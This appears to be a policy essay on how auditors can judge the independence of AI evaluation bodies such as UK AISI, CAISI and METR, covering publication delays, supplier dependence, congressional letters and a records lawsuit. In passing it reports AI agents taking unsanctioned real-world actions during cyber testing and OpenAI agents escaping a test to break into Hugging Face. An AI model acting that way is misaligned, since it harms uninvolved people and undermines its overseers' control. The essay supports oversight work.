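An auditor can learn most from publication delays by comparing those for good news with those for bad. UK AISI published some very bad news quickly on 4 August 2026, when it reported that AI agents under test had gone out of bounds, a week after noticing the incident. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's report embarrassed both UK AISI, which had deliberately given the agents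 internet access, and Anthropic, which backs UK AISI's Alignment Project.

Four weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. Someone who didn't know about the White House's reported request to both Anthropic and OpenAI might suspect retaliation from those two dates alone.

An auditor can learn little from the share of published reports that are adverse without also seeing the unpublished ones. Suppose a body finishes 20 tests in a year and finds serious flaws in eight, but only one of the ten reports it publishes describes a serious flaw. If it had picked the ten at random, the chance of including one or none of the eight would have been about 1%. The body might reply that developers were still fixing the flaws in the other seven. The auditor should then ask when each flaw was fixed, because the body no longer has that reason to withhold a report after the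 fix.

When checking changes to drafts, the auditor should look for edits that altered a score, a warning or a conclusion, and ignore the total number of edits. When Anthropic planned to revise a risk report, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) made such changes easy to check by publishing both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, opened with a sentence stating that METR had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. A government body could print a similar sentence on every report and name the ministers' offices that saw the draft.

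Staff movements are the easiest measure to misread. If 15 of a body's 100 testers leave in a year and nine of them (60%) join developers, that might be normal for the field. It would be more worrying if the nine had tested their future employers and written gentler reports on them than their colleagues did, but even that would be weak evidence with so few people. The auditor should also count the leaders whom politicians remove, since a removal can affect how the next director acts.

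### The withdrawal test

An auditor can measure an evaluation body's dependence on a supplier by checking which of the coming year's planned evaluations could go ahead if that supplier refused to help. For example, if a body plans 40 evaluations and 25 of them need access provided by one company, 15 (37.5%) could go ahead if that company refused.

If the company cooperates but the main compute supplier pulls out, the body loses six of its 40 evaluations. Twenty use the supplier's chips, and the body could move 14 of those to another cloud company within a month.

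The compute supplier might own part of the developer, so the auditor should also ask what would happen if both withdrew at once. If four of the six evaluations that can't move to another supplier also need access from the developer, the body would lose 27 evaluations in total.

| Who withdraws | Evaluations lost | Evaluations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 25 | 15 (37.5%) |
| The compute supplier | 6 | 34 (85%) |
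| Both | 27 | 13 (32.5%) |
| The government that funds the body | 40 | 0 |

Every body that depends on public money fails the last version of the test. Countries differ in how much warning the body would get before a funding cut, and in whether ministers would have to defend the cut in public.

The count gives every evaluation equal weight, so the auditor should repeat it for each risk. If the 25 include every biology test, a refusal would end the body's work on biological weapons, even though more than a third of its programme would continue.

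A well-managed body can still get a low score. If one company makes the strongest models, a sensible body will want to test them often. A body that tested only models it could download would score 100% whichever developer refused it access, but it would miss most of the models that governments worry about.

A notice period can raise the score without changing the plan. If the developer had to give three months' notice before ending access, and ten of the 25 affected evaluations fell within those months, the body would keep 25 of its 40 evaluations, or 62.5%. UK AISI could check its estimate by counting the tests it cancelled or delayed when it lost early access in September 2026.

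### What Congress has asked

Rost, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, sets three conditions for accountability. Others must be able to see what a body does, someone must be able to make it justify itself, and someone must be able to impose consequences. Members of Congress have tried to get the political officials who oversee CAISI to meet the first two conditions.

The first letter came from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to the White House on 26 June 2026 about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", and argued that its public work helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

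In early August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), they objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions".

On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the most specific questions. He gave Commerce Secretary Lutnick until 1 September to justify three reported actions: the removal of Collin Burns and Chris Fall, the removal of documents about the centre's testing agreements with companies, and the blocking of its reports on models.

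Khanna was mainly worried about Chinese propaganda. The administration's AI plan had directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate, but the centre's latest evaluations reportedly left that subject out. An auditor who only counted reports would have missed the change, because the centre still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, after the reported order to stop, so it helps to list the subjects each report covers. The omission from the Kimi K3 assessment has an innocent explanation, since the two bodies were writing a preliminary report on cyber skills and had about a week.

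The letters had little visible effect. In November ABC News still said the centre had stopped publishing its research. A letter from one senator or from a committee's minority can embarrass an official, but the official faces no penalty for ignoring it. A committee majority can subpoena drafts and emails. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct there, can also demand internal records, and would be well placed to find out who stopped each report and why.

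### The lawsuit over the testing framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against threats to American democracy, sued over the secret framework that the White House drew up under Executive Order 14409 for testing AI models before release. NIST, which houses CAISI, is not a defendant, so the case is more about the system in which CAISI works than about CAISI itself.

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy asked four agencies for six categories of records. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) covers the framework's text, participating companies and legal authority, as well as the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The group sued on 1 September and stressed in its *Complaint* (2026) that it did not want the classified benchmarks or the scores that make a model "covered". An auditor could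 likewise ask an evaluation body for its contracts and invoices without requesting the test questions.

The first release came in September, when the White House science office handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for a narrower version of the request, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). This was despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But the government had to provide the lawsuit's most useful result so far, an index describing each record and the reason for withholding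 it.

The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, the government told AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. It wants to keep those names secret because it drew them from confidential customer lists. If so, developers had a large influence on who got early access, because the lists would have limited the choice to their customers. This may be a practical way to find organisations that can use a model quickly, but it could also favour a developer's existing customers over a hospital or water company that needs the same warning.

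The government argues that releasing some of the records could cause "grave damage" to national security. Yet in August, according to the complaint, a White House official told reporters that the government would not necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Both statements could be true, because American rules have long allowed officials to classify some documents after someone requests them. But the White House had also discussed the framework with industry and planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

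The complaint about secrecy has support beyond Protect Democracy, which opposes the administration. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework's release, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours light regulation, said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, and a judge could apply it by ordering the release of the procedures with the technical details blacked out.

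### Parliament and the auditors in Britain

Questions in the British Parliament have produced more facts than the American letters, mostly about people and equipment, such as how the government handled Ian Hogarth's investments and how many chips the public supercomputers have. These facts don't show whether a minister or developer has changed one of UK AISI's findings. A committee could get closer to an answer by asking the institute when each test finished, when the developer first saw the draft report, and when the report came out. It could also ask which reports ministers' offices had read before publication. Committees can summon witnesses and papers, although they have trouble enforcing this against ministers who refuse.

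The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments for Parliament, has a legal right to see their documents. It can check whether a department spends money efficiently, but it may not question the merits of the policy. It could therefore examine whether UK AISI depends too much on one supplier or values free tokens properly, but not whether Britain should test AI models at all. Its 2024 report on AI covered how departments use the technology. Because UK AISI sits inside a department, its spending can be hard to find in much larger accounts, so an audit would have to start by separating the institute's costs from the rest.

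### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR showed how an evaluator can help readers judge its independence when it reviewed a report by Anthropic. The report argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against people's intentions was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

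METR describes the review's limits at the start. The work was fairly light, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all of its own conclusions.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could not share the examples, but it described how they affected its opinion, so readers knew to be less reassured by the public report.

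Anthropic allowed a critical review, but the veto means readers can't tell whether a company has blocked others. Announcing each review in advance would solve this. METR expected better terms in future, and it got them for its next review of the same Anthropic report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether METR's findings depended on what was removed.

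METR also has a record of unwelcome findings. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR's reports are a good standard for disclosure, but they are a less useful guide to how many bad results a government tester should find, because METR depends on developers for access and reviewing a company's argument differs from testing its model.

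### Comparing one evaluator with another

An auditor can compare a body's results with someone else's on the same model or incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' actions, according to Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Anyone could check OpenAI's account against theirs, although OpenAI had invited both groups to investigate.

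If CAISI repeatedly found less danger than UK AISI in the same American models, that would be worth investigating. The auditor would first have to rule out differences in model version, safeguards and token budget.

Joint reports make it harder to compare two evaluation bodies' results because the bodies settle their disagreements before publication. The bodies could keep the benefits of working together by publishing their scores separately and explaining any differences.

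### What secrecy hides

The American government crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. AI safety testing looks very different, as ABC News pointed out. Some of that difference is necessary, because a full account of how a model designed a virus might help someone make one, a risk that crash data doesn't carry.

Secrecy makes every measure in the first table harder to interpret. Outsiders can't calculate the share of adverse reports if they don't know how many tests took place, or measure the delay on a report that never appears. They can't tell whether a deletion protects the recipe for a nerve agent or a company's reputation. The withdrawal test also fails if the list of planned evaluations is secret. A body that is behaving well therefore can't prove it, so honest officials have as much reason as anyone to want better disclosure.

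Most of the facts an auditor needs would not reveal how a test works. Once a year, a body could publish:

- every funder and supplier, with the sum or the value of the free compute, tokens or staff it provided
- the standard terms on access, payment, publication and review of drafts
- the number of tests it finished, how many needed a developer's permission and how many it published
- the number of unpublished reports, divided into those held back for national security, an unfixed flaw, a trade secret or another reason
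- the number of reports whose conclusions changed after a company or minister saw them
- the number of testers who joined from developers or left for them

CAISI announced a rough total of its tests in May 2026, which shows that this number can be public. A count for each developer would need more care. If a company normally releases two models a year and the body reports five tests of its unreleased models, rivals might learn something about the company's plans. The body could publish those counts a year late or combine them across several companies.

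Someone outside the body still has to check that officials use the national security label honestly. In the United States, an inspector general with the right clearance could read a random sample of the withheld reports. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, already oversees GCHQ, and ministers could have the committee oversee UK AISI's secret tests too. An inspector who found nothing dangerous in four of 20 withheld reports could tell the public that number without releasing the reports.
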